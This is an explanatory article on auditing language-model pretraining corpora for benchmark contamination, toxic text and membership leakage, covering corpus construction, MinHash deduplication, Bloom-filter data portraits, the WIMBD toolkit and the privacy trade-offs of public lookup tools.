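# Auditing pretraining corpora for benchmark contamination, toxic text and membership leakage

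## What pretraining corpora are and what an audit of one asks

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text, mostly from the web, on which developers first train a language model. The model learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it, and in doing so gains most of its knowledge and general command of language. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

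Pretraining corpora are too large for anyone to read. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, dates from 2019 and is small by current standards, but it contains about 156 billion tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks). Someone reading 250 tokens a minute without stopping would need almost 1,200 years to finish it. People who publish corpora tend to explain how they made them but not what they contain. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) criticised this habit in *What's in My Big Data?* and built a toolkit, WIMBD, to remedy it. An audit is an attempt to find out what a corpus contains by searching and counting with software.

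### How a web crawl becomes a corpus

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected web pages since 2007 and releases each crawl as a snapshot. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) counted 100 snapshots by mid-2024 and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own web scrapers. Raffel and colleagues (2019) built C4 from the April 2019 snapshot alone to train their T5 model. Their paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, lists each cleaning rule, which makes C4 a good corpus for learning the cleaning process.

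Web pages arrive as HTML, the code a browser uses to display them, so corpus builders have to extract the text. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of each page alongside the HTML. C4's makers used the plain text and found that most of it was menus, error messages and repeated scraps rather than natural language. Later builders often run their own extraction software on the HTML instead. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained models by a fixed recipe on both kinds of text, and the better extraction raised a combined score over 22 tasks by at least 2.5 points. Extraction also determines what an auditor can search. It produces documents, the basic units of a corpus, each usually containing the text from one web address. If the software dropped a table of exam questions from a page, those questions are not in the corpus, even though the page's address is.

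The builders next filter by language, using a classifier that estimates how likely each page is to be in English. C4 kept pages that scored at least 0.99. Dolma, a later corpus, used a different classifier and kept pages that scored at least 0.5, which still removed 61.7% of the data by size (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, *Dolma*, 2024).

Quality filtering is then meant to separate prose from junk text. C4's blunt rules keep only lines that end in a punctuation mark and contain at least three words. They discard any page that has fewer than five sentences or contains the placeholder phrase "lorem ipsum", a curly bracket (a sign of computer code), or a word from a list of obscene terms. When Penedo and colleagues retested these rules on the same snapshot, the end-punctuation rule alone deleted about 30% of the tokens. It also brought the largest single gain on HellaSwag, a benchmark (a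 fixed set of questions with known answers on which researchers score models). Newer pipelines often add a trained classifier that picks out pages resembling good examples. Soldaini and colleagues object to the word "quality" because the filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological".

Penedo and colleagues chose FineWeb's filters by training small models on each candidate version of the data and comparing the models' results on eight benchmarks. Benchmarks can therefore shape a corpus that contains none of their questions, and searching for copied questions would not reveal this influence.

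The web is full of mirrors, templates and reposted text, so the last major step is deduplication. C4 includes only one copy of any repeated three-sentence span. Comparing every text with every other is impractical at this scale, so software compares hashes. A hash is a short, fixed-length number that a function computes from a text. Identical texts always have the same hash, and different texts almost never share one. But moving a single comma completely changes an ordinary hash, so this method finds only exact copies.

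For near-copies, FineWeb's builders used a method named MinHash. It starts from n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, tokens or characters. ("The cat sat on the mat" contains two 5-grams of words.) The software collects the word 5-grams of a document, puts the whole set through 112 different hash functions and keeps the smallest value that each function yields. For any one function, the chance that two documents share this smallest value equals their similarity *s*, the fraction of their combined distinct 5-grams that both contain. The 112 values go into 14 buckets of 8, and two documents count as duplicates if all 8 values agree in at least one bucket. The probability of that is

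$$1-(1-s^8)^{14}$$

which comes to about 5% when the documents share half their 5-grams, 77% at three-quarters and 99% at 85%. A lightly edited copy will therefore usually go, and a loosely reworded one will usually stay.

Penedo and colleagues found that removing duplicates across all 96 of their snapshots hardly improved their models, although they had expected more deduplication to help. It left 4 trillion tokens. In one old snapshot, the tenth of the text that survived was worse than the nine-tenths they had deleted, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens before further filtering. A page that stayed online for years can therefore occur many times in FineWeb, once for each snapshot that includes it.

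Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 at several stages of cleaning. The English part of the April 2019 snapshot held 1.4 trillion tokens in 1.1 billion documents. After all the filters, 156 billion tokens in 365 million documents remained, about a ninth of the tokens and a third of the documents. The starting figures already exclude pages in other languages, so the total loss from the raw crawl is greater.

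### The corpora that auditors search

C4 is one of several public corpora that differ in size and in how much of their text comes from sources other than the general web.

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes a corpus of the same name that the research group EleutherAI assembled from 22 sources. Filtered web pages make up only 18% of it by weight. The rest includes biomedical papers, court opinions, computer code, film subtitles, patents and Enron's corporate emails. EleutherAI repeated the sources it thought better, so one pass through the corpus includes three passes through English Wikipedia.

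RedPajama has two versions. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, made the first as a public imitation of the data behind LLaMA, a model family that Meta released in 2023 without its corpus. The second contains over 100 trillion tokens of mostly unfiltered web text from 84 snapshots, with quality measurements attached so that others can filter it. Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, mixes web pages with code, scientific papers, Reddit posts, public-domain books and Wikipedia. FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face, contains only web text, as does DCLM-baseline, which Li and colleagues filtered from a pool of 240 trillion tokens. The corpus for K2-Horizon, a set of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is much newer. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team reports that about 10 trillion tokens of the models' pretraining data are synthetic,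 meaning that software, mostly other language models, produced the text.

| Corpus | Approximate size | A model trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 156 billion tokens | T5 |
| The Pile | 825 GiB, 300 billion tokens | Pythia |
| RedPajama-V1 | 1.2 trillion tokens | RedPajama-INCITE |
| Dolma | 3 trillion tokens | OLMo |
| DCLM-baseline | 3.8 trillion tokens | DCLM's own 7-billion-parameter model |
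| FineWeb | 15 trillion tokens | Hugging Face's 1.7-billion-parameter test models |
| K2-Horizon's corpus | 22 trillion tokens | K2-Horizon 32B |

The sizes are only roughly comparable because tokenizers split text differently. Dolma has 2.3 trillion words, or 3.1 trillion LLaMA tokens, and published counts for C4 range from 154 to 175 billion. Researchers still use the older corpora. The experiments in *UltraX* (2026), a study of data refinement, use samples of 20 billion tokens each from FineWeb and the second RedPajama.

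### Three questions about a corpus

People first want to know whether a corpus contains test items. The makers of a benchmark often divide their examples into a training set, from which a model may learn, and a test set, which they hold back for scoring it. This train/test split lets a score reflect ability. A model that has already seen the test items, like a student who has seen the exam paper, may score well without having learned the subject. A pretraining corpus is contaminated if it contains test items or text that gives their answers away. Dodge and colleagues take the strict view that if the answers are in the corpus, there is no valid split and the test set is unfit for evaluating the model.

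Evaluators ask this question to interpret scores, and developers ask it to defend them. Li and colleagues, who run a competition for the best training set, ask every entrant to report overlap with the tests. Developers who try to remove overlap may still miss some. Gao and colleagues set aside 0.1% of the Pile as a test set and tried to remove duplicates, but warned that some documents might still appear in both the test set and the training data.

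Toxic text (hateful, abusive, obscene or otherwise harmful) in a corpus mostly concerns developers, since a model can reproduce text it was trained on. An auditor must first decide what counts as toxic, but Soldaini and colleagues point out that toxicity has no single definition and that existing detection methods discriminate against minority groups. An audit can therefore only report how much text a particular word list or classifier marks as toxic.

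An audit can also check whether a particular document is in the corpus. Authors ask this about their books, and people may ask it about texts that name them. The answer can matter legally, as the case of Books3 shows. Books3 is a collection of books copied from a private file-sharing site, and it makes up about 12% of the Pile by weight. Weber and colleagues included it in RedPajama and then took it down over copyright. Soldaini and colleagues left it out of Dolma because of the lawsuits around it. They also filtered out personal information, which earlier corpus builders had seldom discussed doing.

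A reliable answer to this last question can cause harm. A novelist may want proof that a developer used their novel, but someone who once posted about an illness on a forum may not want strangers to be able to confirm that the post is in a training set. Membership leakage occurs when a model or tool reveals that a particular text was in the training data. A public search tool can cause it as easily as a model can.

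### Searching the corpus or probing the model

Investigators can approach these questions with a corpus audit or a model probe. A corpus audit searches the training text itself. For a single text, this is membership lookup, which shows whether the text is present, subject to errors in the search tool. A model probe uses the finished model's answers to prompts, or the probabilities it assigns to words, to infer what was in the training text. For a single text, this is membership inference. The result is always a guess of varying reliability, because a model may not retain a page it was trained on and can produce a sentence that was not in its training text.

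An audit of a corpus also gives only partial information about a model trained on it. Weber and colleagues trained the smaller RedPajama-INCITE model on 800 billion tokens from a corpus of 1.2 trillion, so at least a third of the corpus was not used. Even a text that was used may have left no usable trace in the model. What a corpus contains, what a model learned from it and what a benchmark score shows are separate matters, and evidence about one is at best indirect evidence about the others.

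The larger obstacle is that auditors need the corpus itself, and a close reproduction is not quite enough. LLaMA's developers named their sources but not which Common Crawl snapshots they used, so Weber and colleagues had to choose five themselves when they built RedPajama to reproduce the corpus. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.1 points lower than the original on one suite of tests, and they suspected that differences in the data were part of the reason. A test question found in RedPajama may well have been in LLaMA's corpus too, but nobody outside Meta can check.

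### Who publishes training data in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their corpora. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, such companies usually share basics like the date data collection stopped or the main kinds of source. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored major developers out of 100 for transparency and found that the average had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year, with training data among the most opaque areas. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers to post summaries of their training datasets, and AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that all three companies have done so. But a summary that lists kinds of source cannot show whether a given exam question or blog post is in the data.

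Many other developers release a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, but not its corpus. Examples include DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 models and model groups, released up to August 2026, against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. None of the 27 open-weight entries gave enough information for an outsider to reproduce the data. Disclosure fell more often than it rose between successive releases in the same family, with lower scores in 11 of 24 comparisons and higher scores in 6. The first LLaMA report gave the proportions of its named sources, but no later Llama report in the study does.

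That leaves a small group of models whose training data outsiders can examine, including OLMo 3, the Swiss model Apertus, Marin and the K2 models. Islam and Zaman counted 14 such entries, some of them several years old. Even these open models still need auditing, because none of the 41 entries met the criterion for reporting overlap between training data and tests, which requires figures for all relevant evaluations. Some developers had published figures only for selected benchmarks.

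Even a fully public corpus may now include text generated by models whose own training data is private. Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B generated much of the synthetic mathematics in K2-Horizon's training data, and their developers have not released the corpora they were trained on. An auditor can search all of the synthetic text, but not those corpora.

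## Looking up whether a text is in a corpus: Data Portraits

In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) argue that every developer should publish a data portrait, a file or tool that lets outsiders check whether a text is in the training data. They call this check membership inference, a term other researchers mostly reserve for guesses based on a model's behaviour. Their own portrait of the Pile is about 3% of the corpus's size and contains none of its text.

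### What counts as the same text

Whether a lookup finds a text often depends on the rule for deciding when two texts match. If whole documents have to match, a blog post that someone reposted with a new footer counts as absent even though the corpus contains every sentence of it. Matching shorter passages avoids this. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) searched OLMo 2's entire released training set for each sentence of its own unpublished dataset, to be sure the model had not seen it. Even a sentence search can miss a match if a stray line break interrupts the sentence. *WinoWhat* (2025) therefore found the longest run of words that a test sentence shared with the corpus, extracted the text around each occurrence and had a language model judge whether the full sentence was there.

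Most definitions of membership use n-grams. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general definition, in which a text is a member of a dataset if it shares at least one n-gram with any document there. If n is the length of the whole text, only a verbatim copy counts, but if n is one word, almost any English sentence is a member of almost any English corpus. Developers choose lengths between these extremes. OpenAI matched strings of 50 characters for GPT-4, and Meta matched runs of 8 tokens for Llama 3. Other definitions require more than one match. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) calculates what share of a text's 50-character strings occur in the corpus and calls the text clean if the share is below 20%.

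No value of n corresponds exactly to what a model can reproduce. Liu and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences that a model could finish word for word when given the first 25 tokens. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still finish about 40% of them. A stricter filter, which also deleted partial matches, reduced this to about 1%. Some of the sequences the model could still finish had near-copies or shorter fragments left in the data, and others were predictable, such as counting. They also built training sets that contained no n-gram of a chosen text, only shorter fragments of it, and a model fine-tuned on them learned to recite the text. An auditor who reports that a text is absent from a corpus should therefore state the matching rule used.

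### The tools on offer

Marone and Van Durme list six properties that a lookup tool should have. It should be fast enough for other programs to call, and lightweight, which they take to mean not much more expensive than storing the corpus. It should avoid redistributing the text, because laws or contracts forbid passing some of it on. It should run locally, so that people can search for their own phone number without sending it to a stranger. It should show where in the corpus each match occurs. Finally, it should support both approximate matching, for finding similar texts, and exact matching, which is usually what a search for personal information needs.

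Marone and Van Durme compare four tools on these points. The simplest is grep, a standard program that searches files for a string. It needs only the corpus but has to read all of it for every query. A full-text index works like a web search engine and usually ranks documents by BM25, a formula that gives higher scores to documents that share rare words with the query. In *The ROOTS Search Tool*, Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023) built one for ROOTS, the 1.6-terabyte multilingual corpus used to train the model BLOOM. A suffix array, which the next section covers, lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so it can find any exact string quickly. One implementation for C4 required a machine with more than 600 GB of memory. The fourth tool is Marone and Van Durme's own, based on a Bloom filter.

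| Tool | Size relative to the corpus | Avoids redistributing text | Runs locally | Shows where a match is | Fuzzy matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grep | 1.0 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full-text index | 1.80 (ROOTS) | No | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Suffix array | 1.92 (C4) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strided Bloom filter | 0.03 (the Pile) | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Two of the six properties conflict, because a tool that shows the context of a match has to store the text, and anyone who distributes the tool then distributes the text too. Marone and Van Durme left out context and fuzzy matching, which made the file small enough to fit in the memory of an ordinary server.

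### How a Bloom filter works

Burton Bloom invented the Bloom filter in 1970 for a hyphenation program, and early Unix spell-checkers used it to avoid storing a dictionary. Broder and Mitzenmacher (2004) set out the mathematics in *Network Applications of Bloom Filters*.

A Bloom filter consists of a row of *m* bits, all initially 0, and *k* hash functions, each of which maps a text to a position in the row. To store a text, the software computes its *k* positions and sets the bits there to 1. To look a text up, it computes the same *k* positions and reads the bits. If any bit is 0, the text is definitely not in the set, because storing it would have set that bit to 1. If all are 1, the text is probably in the set, but a combination of other texts may have set the same bits.

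Suppose the row has 12 bits and there are three hash functions. Storing one text sets bits 2, 5 and 11, and storing another sets bits 3, 5 and 8. A query that hashes to 2, 7 and 8 was definitely not stored, because bit 7 is still 0. A query that hashes to 3, 8 and 11 gives a false positive, because the two stored texts together set all three bits even though neither is the same as the query.

The rate of false positives follows from how full the row is. After the software has stored *N* texts, it has set a random position *kN* times, and each time it missed a given bit with probability 1 − 1/*m*. The chance that the bit is still 0 is therefore about $e^{-kN/m}$. A text outside the set passes only if all *k* of its bits are 1, so the false-positive rate is

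$$p \approx \left(1-e^{-kN/m}\right)^k$$

Adding hash functions gives each query more chances to find a 0, but it also fills the row faster. The best compromise is $k = (m/N)\ln 2$. At that point half the bits are 1 and *p* is simply $(1/2)^k$. Solving for the number of bits per stored text gives

$$\frac{m}{N}=\frac{\log_2(1/p)}{\ln 2}\approx 1.44\,\log_2(1/p)$$

For a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, log₂(1000) is 9.97, so the filter needs ten hash functions and 14.4 bits per text, regardless of the text's length. Fifty characters of plain English, for example, take up 400 bits on disk but about 14 in the filter. Broder and Mitzenmacher show that any structure with the same error rate and no false negatives needs at least log₂(1/*p*) bits per item, about 10 here, so a better design could not save much more.

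Marone and Van Durme's figures agree with the formula. They report about 14 bits per stored piece at a false-positive rate of one in 1,000. For the Pile, they report file sizes of 18, 27 and 36 GB at rates of one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. The formula gives 9.6, 14.4 and 19.2 bits per piece at those rates, which is the same ratio of 2 to 3 to 4. Each tenfold reduction in the false-positive rate therefore adds 9 GB to the file.

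A plain Bloom filter does not allow deletions, because clearing one text's bits could erase another text that shares them. If authors can ask for their work to be removed from the corpus, the developer has to rebuild the filter after each round of removals. A variant that replaces each bit with a small counter allows deletions, but each counter usually needs four bits, which would quadruple the file size.

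### Storing every fiftieth piece

The filter for the Pile stores 50-character strings. Marone and Van Durme chose this length partly because OpenAI had checked GPT-2's training data for shared 8-grams, and an 8-gram in the Pile averages about 52 characters. They also found that 79% of 10-character strings in a large sample of the Pile occurred elsewhere in the sample, compared with 7.5% of 25-character strings and 1.6% of 50-character strings. A 50-character match therefore usually identifies a particular piece of writing.

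The software cuts each document into 50-character strings that do not overlap (characters 1 to 50, 51 to 100 and so on) and stores only those. Storing the strings that start at almost every character would take about fifty times the space, well over a terabyte, which is more than the corpus itself. A user doesn't know where the cuts fell in the original document, so the software checks the 50-character strings at every offset in the query. The word "strided" in the tool's name refers to this combination of storing strings at 50-character intervals and checking the query one character at a time.

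The paper's toy example uses pieces of 4 characters. A document contains the letters abcdefghijklmn, and the filter stores bcde, fghi and jklm. The a ends the previous piece, and the n starts the next. When someone queries the whole string, the software checks its eleven 4-letter substrings, from abcd to klmn, and the filter returns hits for the three that start at positions 2, 6 and 10. Because the hits are exactly 4 apart, the software chains them and infers that bcdefghijklm is in the corpus, but it can't confirm the a or the n.

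A shorter query can fail even when it appears in the document. The string defg straddles a cut, so it matches no stored piece, and even the six letters cdefgh contain no complete piece. Adding one more letter gives cdefghi, which contains the piece fghi. A new piece begins every n characters, so at least one begins within the first n characters of any copied string and ends by character 2n − 1. A copied string of that length therefore always produces a hit. The length is 7 characters in the toy example and 99 in the real filter.

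Below 99 characters, a hit depends partly on where the cuts fall. If the corpus contains one copy of a string of length *L*, between 50 and 99 characters, the chance of a hit is (*L* − 49)/50. That is 52% for a string of 75 characters and 2% for one of 50. More copies raise the chance, since the cuts probably fall differently in each. The Bloom filter never misses a piece it stores, but the tool as a whole can miss texts, especially short exam questions. It can also miss a long, edited text, because a hit is guaranteed only when at least 99 characters in a row are unchanged.

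Chaining matters because single hits are weak evidence. A 99-character query contains fifty strings to check. If each has a one in a thousand chance of a false hit, the chance of at least one is about 5%, and for a 1,000-character query it is about 61%. A false chain of two requires two errors exactly 50 characters apart, and the chance of a false chain of three from any given starting point is one in a billion. But the software does not check the order of the pieces. In the toy example it would accept fghibcde, which joins two stored pieces in the wrong order. With 50-character pieces this is very unlikely to happen by accident, but someone who knew where the stored pieces begin and end could do it on purpose.

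### Tests on known text

Marone and Van Durme tested the filter as a classifier on passages from the Pile and paragraphs from New York Times articles published from 7 to 18 August 2023, almost three years after the Pile was created. They counted a passage as present if its longest chain covered more than 90% of it. The filter classified every passage correctly, taking 0.015 seconds for each. A full-text search on the first 200 characters was also perfect but took 11.28 seconds. Searching on only 50 characters cut the time to 1.81 seconds but lowered the F1 score, which reflects both missed and false matches, from a perfect 1 to 0.57.

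This was a small, easy test. The set had about 5,500 words, and every passage was either a verbatim copy or entirely new, so the test didn't measure how well the filter detects edited copies. The 90% rule also works better for long texts than short ones. A verbatim passage of 300 characters usually contains five complete 50-character pieces, which cover only 83% of its length, so it doesn't count. The speed comparison is more informative, although the search engine returns documents and the filter returns only a yes or no.

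The newspaper text produced some isolated hits but no chains. Marone and Van Durme checked the hits against a full-text index and found a false-positive rate of 7 in 10,000, slightly lower than the design rate. A few hits were real but coincidental matches. For example, the name "National Counterintelligence and Security Center", with the comma and quotation mark that follow it, is 50 characters long and occurs in both the Pile and the newspaper.

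### Looking for test sets in the Pile

Marone and Van Durme then used the filter on the answers from several benchmarks. They needed a measure that allows for the characters lost at the cuts. A text of *L* characters contains *L* − *n* + 1 strings of length *n*, and each is a stored piece in exactly one of the *n* possible positions of the cuts. If the corpus contains the text in full, the expected number of hits is therefore

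$$E(L,n)=\frac{L-n+1}{n}$$

For the 14 letters in the toy example, this is 11/4, or 2.75, because three of the four possible positions give three hits and the fourth gives two. Expected overlap is the total number of pieces in each text's longest chain across the test set, divided by the sum of these expected values. It would be close to 100% if the corpus contained every text in full.

For XSum, a set of one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles, expected overlap with the Pile was 40.12%. For TIFU, a set of Reddit posts and their summaries, it was 4.12% for the short summaries and 3.86% for the long ones. Many TIFU summaries are too short to guarantee a hit, so the true figures may be higher. For AMR2.0, a set of sentences paired with diagrams of their meaning, it was 8.12% in the form its publisher distributes and 8.06% as plain text. The software checked all 136,000 texts in 16.5 seconds.

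Partial matches in many XSum summaries would produce the same 40% figure as full copies of a few, so it is not the share of summaries that are in the Pile. The benchmark itself may not have leaked, because BBC articles are easy to scrape and could have brought the matching text with them. The AMR2.0 result is smaller but more suspicious. Translators wrote some of the dataset's English sentences specially for it, and its licence typically forbids redistribution, so that text should not be on the open web. The small gap between 8.12% and 8.06% is weak evidence of a leak. Marone and Van Durme had better evidence from a manual search, which found the publisher's data on GitHub.

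They also checked test sets from the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), whose human translations are used to score translation software. They checked only the non-English side, because the English side is usually published news. The longest match was 700 characters, from the 2013 English–French set, and most of the other long matches also came from older sets. However, the Pile contains the full text of a document from the 2020 set for Inuktitut, a language of the Canadian Arctic. Some of these matches may be harmless too. The label on the 700-character match names the newspaper *Le Monde*, so the French text was probably the original article and the English text its translation.

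A model trained on the Pile has not necessarily memorised any of this. Piktus and colleagues give an example from ROOTS, where their tool found at least 47 sources for Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech and at least 7 for a less famous passage from *Macbeth*. BLOOM, which was trained on ROOTS, could complete the Hamlet speech but not the *Macbeth* passage.

### Checking code as a model writes it

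A code model can reproduce someone else's program without its licence, and the person using the model has no way of noticing. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) describes a 15.5-billion-parameter code model that came with a lookup tool for detecting such copying. Its training data is a cleaned part of The Stack, a collection of openly licensed code from GitHub, and a Bloom filter of that data takes up 26 GB. An extension for the code editor VSCode sends the model's output to the filter and highlights any stretch that matches. According to Marone and Van Durme, the service runs on one cloud machine with 32 GB of memory and answers most queries in tens of milliseconds.

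The filter cannot identify the file a match came from, so the user then searches a BM25 index of the same data, which returns the source file and repository. Neither tool distinguishes protected code from common boilerplate. A third tool, Am I in The Stack, lets developers check by repository name whether their code is in the dataset and ask for its removal. But other people may have copied the code into their own repositories, and only a search by content will find those copies.

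According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, developers still have this right of removal with the latest version of the dataset, and the cleaned training portion is 15.9 terabytes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) shows that tracing generated code is still an active problem.

Researchers can also use lookups to study what a model takes from its data. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) asked whether code models repeat bugs in their training data. They looked up 16,899 real buggy Java statements, and the later correction of each, in a 90 GB Bloom filter of The Stack v2. The StarCoder2 models were trained on that dataset, which also supplies much of the code for two other models they tested. The need for public training data limited their choice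 of models. Of the 50 best performers on one coding benchmark in October 2025, only two had such data, and both were versions of StarCoder2.

Most of the statements were too short for a reliable lookup, so the researchers padded them to 99 characters with the code on either side. The filter matched neither the bug nor the correction in 67% of pairs, both in 13%, only the correction in 14% and only the bug in 7%. The researchers then had the models generate each statement from the code before it. The models produced the bug more often than the correction in all four groups, and most often when only the bug was in the corpus. Having only the correction in the corpus helped very little.

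The results differed when the researchers compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the two versions. With the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2, the correction had the higher average token probability in 60% of pairs when only the correction was in the corpus, and in 38% when only the bug was. When they compared the least likely token in each version instead, the correction had the higher probability in 68% and 78% of pairs, respectively. So a model can assign the right code a higher probability on one measure and still write the wrong code.

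There are two reasons for caution about the size of the effect. First, the study's reported filter error rate of 0.1% applies to a single 50-character string. A padded statement contains fifty of these strings and counts as present if any one of them matches, so around 5% of absent statements could be wrongly counted as present. At that rate, several hundred of the 1,109 pairs in the bug-only group may not belong there. These errors would tend to hide a real effect of exposure, since they mix unseen pairs in with seen ones. Second, the groups differ in other ways. Bugs in the bug-only group had survived an average of 14,152 commits (saved changes to a project) before being fixed, compared with 6,169 for the whole set. A bug that goes unnoticed for so long may also look like normal code to a model, whether or not it was in the training data.

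### What a lookup tool gives away

A lookup tool's design determines how much users can learn about a corpus beyond whether it contains a given text. Sharing the corpus so that people can search it with grep discloses everything. Sharing a suffix array does too, because the array is useful only with the full text.

Keeping the text on a server and answering queries from there only partly protects it from being copied. Marone and Van Durme warn that someone could recover whole documents from a suffix-array service by sending repeated queries that extend each match. Piktus and colleagues limit the ROOTS tool's results to snippets of 128 words and argue that this leaves no practical way to rebuild the corpus. That is probably true of all 1.6 terabytes, but a user might still piece together a single document. An exact search returns the words on both sides of a match, so the user could search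 for the end of one snippet to get the next, and a few dozen queries would cover several thousand words. The tool also blacks out email addresses and other personal details that its software recognises, because part of the corpus still contains them.

A Bloom filter contains no text, so an attacker has to guess what is in it and check each guess. Hashing gives little protection when there are few enough possible texts to try them all, but there are far too many 50-character strings for that. The greater danger would be extending a known passage. If the filter stored every 50-character string in a document, an attacker could take one that matched, drop its first character and try each possible next character at the end, recovering the document one character at a time. Because the filter stores only non-overlapping strings, the attacker has to guess the next 50 characters all at once. Marone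 and Van Durme borrow a phrase for this level of protection from *Better than nothing privacy with bloom filters* (2012), which studies how much ambiguity such filters leave about their contents.

The protection is weakest where most of a piece is predictable. If only a four-digit number varies in a form letter, and an attacker has worked out from the surrounding text where each piece begins and ends, the attacker can try all 10,000 numbers in seconds. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the filter would match the right number and about ten wrong ones. At one in ten thousand, it would match only about one wrong number, so making the filter more accurate also makes the text easier to recover.

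Attacks on encoded personal records are another reason not to treat hashes as secret. Organisations sometimes encode each record as a Bloom filter so that they can match records across databases without exchanging names. Mortl and Dewri (2022) note that researchers have found many attacks on these encodings, and that techniques for hardening them have also proved vulnerable. These attacks may not work on a corpus, because a separate filter for each person leaves patterns that a single filter for billions of pieces of text would obscure.

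A filter can also be used to learn about the collection as a whole. Broder and Mitzenmacher show that the share of bits still at 0 gives a good estimate of how many items the filter contains. If two filters have the same size and hash functions, anyone can estimate how many items they have in common. So an outsider could build a filter for a known collection, such as Books3, and compare it with a company's filter to estimate how much of that collection the company had used.

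Marone and Van Durme say that the maker of a model like ChatGPT could in principle publish a filter without revealing its exact training data. They are mostly right about the text, because nobody could recover an unknown novel from the hashes. But a company may be more anxious to hide which sources it used, and the filter would do almost nothing to hide them. Anyone with a copy of the novel, or of a stranger's forum post, could confirm in a fraction of a second that it was in the corpus, so publishing the filter would also cause membership leakage.

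The company could keep the filter on its own server and limit the number of queries. GitHub runs a hosted check of this sort that gives the address of public code matching a suggestion from its Copilot assistant. But a person checking for private information would have to send it to the company. Outsiders would also have to trust that the filter was complete, since the company could leave out awkward documents before building it. A query for an omitted document would return the same answer as a query for a text that was never in the corpus.

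## Counting and searching a whole corpus: WIMBD and full-text indexes

A Bloom filter is useful only for looking up a text you already have. It can't show which passages a corpus repeats most often, how long its documents are or what text surrounds a match. Answering those questions requires the corpus itself and software that can scan or search it in a reasonable time. WIMBD, the toolkit by Elazar and colleagues, counts by reading the whole corpus and searches with an index, a data structure that finds a string without reading everything.

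"What's In My Big Data?" (WIMBD) reports sixteen analyses of ten corpora totaling over 35 terabytes. Four of the corpora are C4, the Pile, RedPajama and The Stack. The others are OpenWebText, which imitates GPT-2's training data; two large web corpora, OSCAR and mC4-en; S2ORC and peS2o, which contain academic papers; and LAION-2B-en, which contains 2.3 billion English image captions.

### Counting with and without hashes

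WIMBD counts by map-reduce, a standard way of dividing work among many processors. Each processor tallies some of the documents, and the software then adds the tallies together. The order of the documents doesn't matter, so all 224 processors on the machine Elazar and colleagues used could work at once.

Some tallies are small enough to keep exactly. C4's pages come from about 15.7 million web domains, and a list of them with counts fits easily in memory. A tally of every run of ten tokens does not fit, because most runs are new and each new one needs its own entry. Finding duplicates has the same problem, since holding every C4 document in memory for comparison would take more than 800 GB. In these cases WIMBD hashes each item to a slot in a fixed-size table and keeps the count there, without storing the item's text.

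| Operation | Analyses |
|---|---|
| Exact counting | Summary statistics, web domains, URL schemes, URL suffixes, dates, countries, languages, document lengths, toxic text, personal data, sentiment around demographic terms |
| Hashed counting | Commonest and rarest n-grams, duplicates, similarity of vocabulary between corpora, shared documents between corpora |
| Searching | Benchmark contamination |

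When two n-grams hash to the same slot, their counts merge, so a reported count can be too high but never too low. WIMBD estimates the number of distinct n-grams by counting the slots in use, so these collisions make that estimate too low. Elazar and colleagues estimate that The Stack contains 4,294,966,820 distinct tokens, just 476 short of 2³², so the table almost certainly had 2³² slots and was nearly full. The formula for the share of bits still at 0 in a Bloom filter, applied with one hash function, suggests that the true number is closer to 70 billion.

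The full set of analyses took about 47 hours on C4 and cost about 443 dollars in machine time, not including the search engine. Finding duplicates took less than nine minutes of that time, and measuring sentiment around demographic terms took almost twelve hours. Any developer with the budget to train a model can therefore afford to count what is in its corpus.

Even simple counts revealed text that filters had missed. One of the most common ten-token sequences in C4 is a row of ten question marks, which occurs about 9 million times. In the Pile, the most common is a row of ten hyphens.

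### How much of each corpus is duplicated

To find duplicates, Elazar and colleagues hashed the full text of each document and looked for hashes that occurred more than once. They repeated the count with a different random seed in case different documents had shared a hash, and none of the more than 7 billion counts changed.

| Corpus | Documents with an exact copy | Share of all documents | Share that keeping one copy of each would remove |
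|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| S2ORC | 3.7 million | 33% | 17% |
| OSCAR | 165 million | 38% | 34% |
| RedPajama | 460 million | 49% | 26% |
| LAION-2B-en | 1.25 billion | 54% | 39% |
| The Pile | 139 million | 66% | 35% |

The last column, derived from their counts of distinct texts, is needed because they count the original as a duplicate. If a corpus contained every document exactly twice, all of it would count as duplicated, but deleting half would remove the duplication. The Pile is roughly in this position, since a duplicated text occurs there 2.1 times on average. Its high share of duplicates is expected because its makers repeated some sources on purpose.

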